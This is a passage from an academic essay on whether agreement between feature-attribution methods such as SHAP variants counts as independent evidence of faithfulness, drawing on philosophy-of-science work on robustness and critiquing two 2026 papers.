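Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, object that scientists usually establish independence by pointing to different instruments, materials or theories, and that such differences are not enough. What matters is whether the results are independent in probability. If H is the hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence for it, the condition is

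P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) · P(E₂ | H)

and the same must hold if H is false. The strength of each piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H). Under this condition the two ratios multiply, so the pieces together support H more than either does alone.

Without conditional independence, two pieces of evidence that each support a hypothesis can together count against it. In one of their examples, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Each trait occurs in 60 percent of the La Jolla suspects and 40 percent of the others, so each alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla to 60 percent. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the two traits together lower that probability to 33 percent. The laboratory tests for hair and blood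 have nothing in common, but the traits are still not independent within each group of suspects.

Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived. Their more practical point is that researchers seldom know the probabilities needed to verify the condition. With attributions, too, two methods with quite different formulas may both fail on networks with strong interactions, and one can't tell how often by comparing the formulas. One could find out by running both methods on many models with known rankings. If each method failed on 30 of 100 models and the failures were independent, both would fail on about nine of the same models. If both failed on 28 of the same models, agreement between them would add little evidence.

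Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that even the best examples of robustness in science don't meet such conditions. He proposes instead that a new result adds support if it rules out a rival explanation that earlier results had left open. In 1827 Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and some force in living matter might have caused the motion. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals. The two experiments were nearly identical, but the second ruled out that explanation because the minerals weren't living matter.

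Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for some experiments but argues that it is harder to apply to agreement among models. A fact about the world explains why several models give the same result only if the models can detect that fact, just as a person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale works. Explaining agreement between attribution methods requires the same assumption. Two methods may both rank debt first because debt matters most to the network's output, but this explanation works only if both methods can detect which features matter.

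### Checks for a comparison

Two rankings can agree without being faithful. Schupbach's rule suggests testing each alternative explanation for the agreement with a comparison in which it predicts a different result than faithfulness does.

Both rankings should describe the same model and the same quantity. GANDALF's comparison with XGBoost probably met neither condition, and OpenXAI's comparison of SHAP with coefficients did not meet the second. A mismatch mainly makes disagreement hard to interpret, but it also weakens agreement as evidence. In the Bayesian model, if two right methods agreed only 30 percent of the time because they measured different things, agreement at c = 0.9 would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.44.

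The two methods should have different derivations, which a researcher can check by writing out both formulas and looking for common factors. For example, IFENet's importance score is a factor in its own GradientSHAP reference. To measure the effect of a shared factor, a researcher can keep it, replace the rest of the formula with random numbers, and record how well the two rankings still agree. The reported agreement should be clearly higher than this baseline. It also helps to choose a model with interactions, because many methods must agree on an additive model.

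A random ranking should agree poorly with GradientSHAP, but chance agreement is more likely when there are few features. A random ranking reaches a Kendall's τ of at least 0.5 in 12 percent of cases with five features and in 2 percent with ten. Beating random rankings is weak evidence that a method is faithful, because unfaithful methods are rarely random. For example, ranking the features by their correlation with the target doesn't involve the model at all, but it may agree well with GradientSHAP if the model has learned the obvious patterns. A comparison should therefore include a ranking that doesn't use the model, as XAI-TRIS did with its edge filter.

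Agreement should also be low for a randomised model. This control replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, applies the new method to the result, and compares its ranking with the reference ranking for the trained network. If agreement is still high, it came from something other than what the network learned.

For example, suppose linear models have three features whose average distances from the baseline are 100, 10 and 1, and whose weights are all between 1 and 5. The average contributions are at least 100 for x₁, between 10 and 50 for x₂, and at most 5 for x₃. All such models have the same feature ranking, so τ between the rankings for a trained model and a random one is 1. The ranking is correct for both, but the agreement is no evidence that the method responds to the weights. Putting the features on a common scale before training would make the control more useful.

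Applying both methods to the randomised network is a different test. High agreement there is not in itself a bad sign, because both methods may be accurate for that network.

The result should also hold under references with different assumptions. On DistilBERT, switching the reference from GradientSHAP to Deep SHAP reversed the order of four methods. In the Bayesian model with c = 0.9, agreement with a second, equally good reference raises the probability from 0.72 to 0.87, provided the two agreements are independent. If the second reference always matches the first, the probability stays at 0.72. If its c is only 0.1, the probability rises to 0.98, so agreement with one reference that has different weaknesses is stronger evidence than agreement with several methods closely related to GradientSHAP.

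Finally, the reference method should have passed a test, either on a model with a known feature ranking or against the measured effects of direct interventions. The test has to resemble the intended use. For instance, GradientSHAP's success on simulated survival data doesn't make it a reliable reference for a transformer.

### Two uses of agreement in 2026

Two papers from 2026 draw very different conclusions from agreement between rankings. *SymbolLM-FE* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that creates new columns for a table by combining existing ones. Before searching for useful formulas, the system sorts the features by their Spearman correlation with the target. To justify this choice, the researchers compared the feature rankings from four measures of relevance. Spearman had the highest agreement (Kendall's τ of 0.65), followed by Pearson correlation (0.59), SHAP (0.52)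 and mutual information (0.48). Each figure is presumably a measure's average agreement with the other three. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Spearman gives the most reliable assessment of feature relevance.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so each raises the other's score. Suppose these two agree at 0.9 and every other pair agrees at 0.5. Spearman and Pearson would then average 0.63, while SHAP and mutual information would average 0.50, which is close to the published pattern. Without Pearson, the three remaining measures would tie at 0.50. Recomputing the published averages without Pearson would show how much of Spearman's lead comes from this overlap.

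Choosing by consensus can also penalise a measure for detecting a relationship the others miss. If the target is high at both extremes of a feature and low in the middle, Spearman and Pearson may be near zero, while mutual information detects the link. Three of the measures also describe the data, whereas SHAP describes a model, so their agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness to any model.

Another experiment better supports Cheng and colleagues' choice, since the system performed slightly worse without the Spearman sorting. The experiment tests the ranking for its intended purpose, but it doesn't show that Spearman is better than the other three measures.

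Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. Their method splits a model's output into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interactions between features. They ranked features by the average size of their main effects and compared the rankings with those from SHAP methods on five datasets. The average Spearman correlation was 0.91 with TreeSHAP and 0.93 with both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP. They claim less, however, stating that these results do not establish "accuracy against a ground-truth explanation".

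This caution is justified because the two approaches share a mathematical basis. When features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its main effect in the same decomposition plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. The rankings will therefore be similar whenever interactions are small, and Ferrere and colleagues found that their trained models were close to additive.

The lowest correlation, 0.76, is between the rankings by TreeSHAP and by main effects on a bike-rental dataset with eight features. Seven of the features are in the same order in both rankings. The other, apparently the day of the week, ranks third by TreeSHAP and seventh by main effects, probably because it matters mostly by changing which hours are busy. That is an interaction, and only TreeSHAP's ranking includes interactions, so both rankings could be right.

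To test accuracy, Ferrere and colleagues used a function with known main effects and three features, one of them irrelevant. Their estimates, like those of KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, followed the known effects closely, and all three methods scored the irrelevant feature near zero. The features were only weakly correlated, at 0.17, but the results were similar in a version with stronger dependence. The test is small, but it is better evidence of accuracy than the correlations of 0.9 because the correct answer did not come from SHAP.
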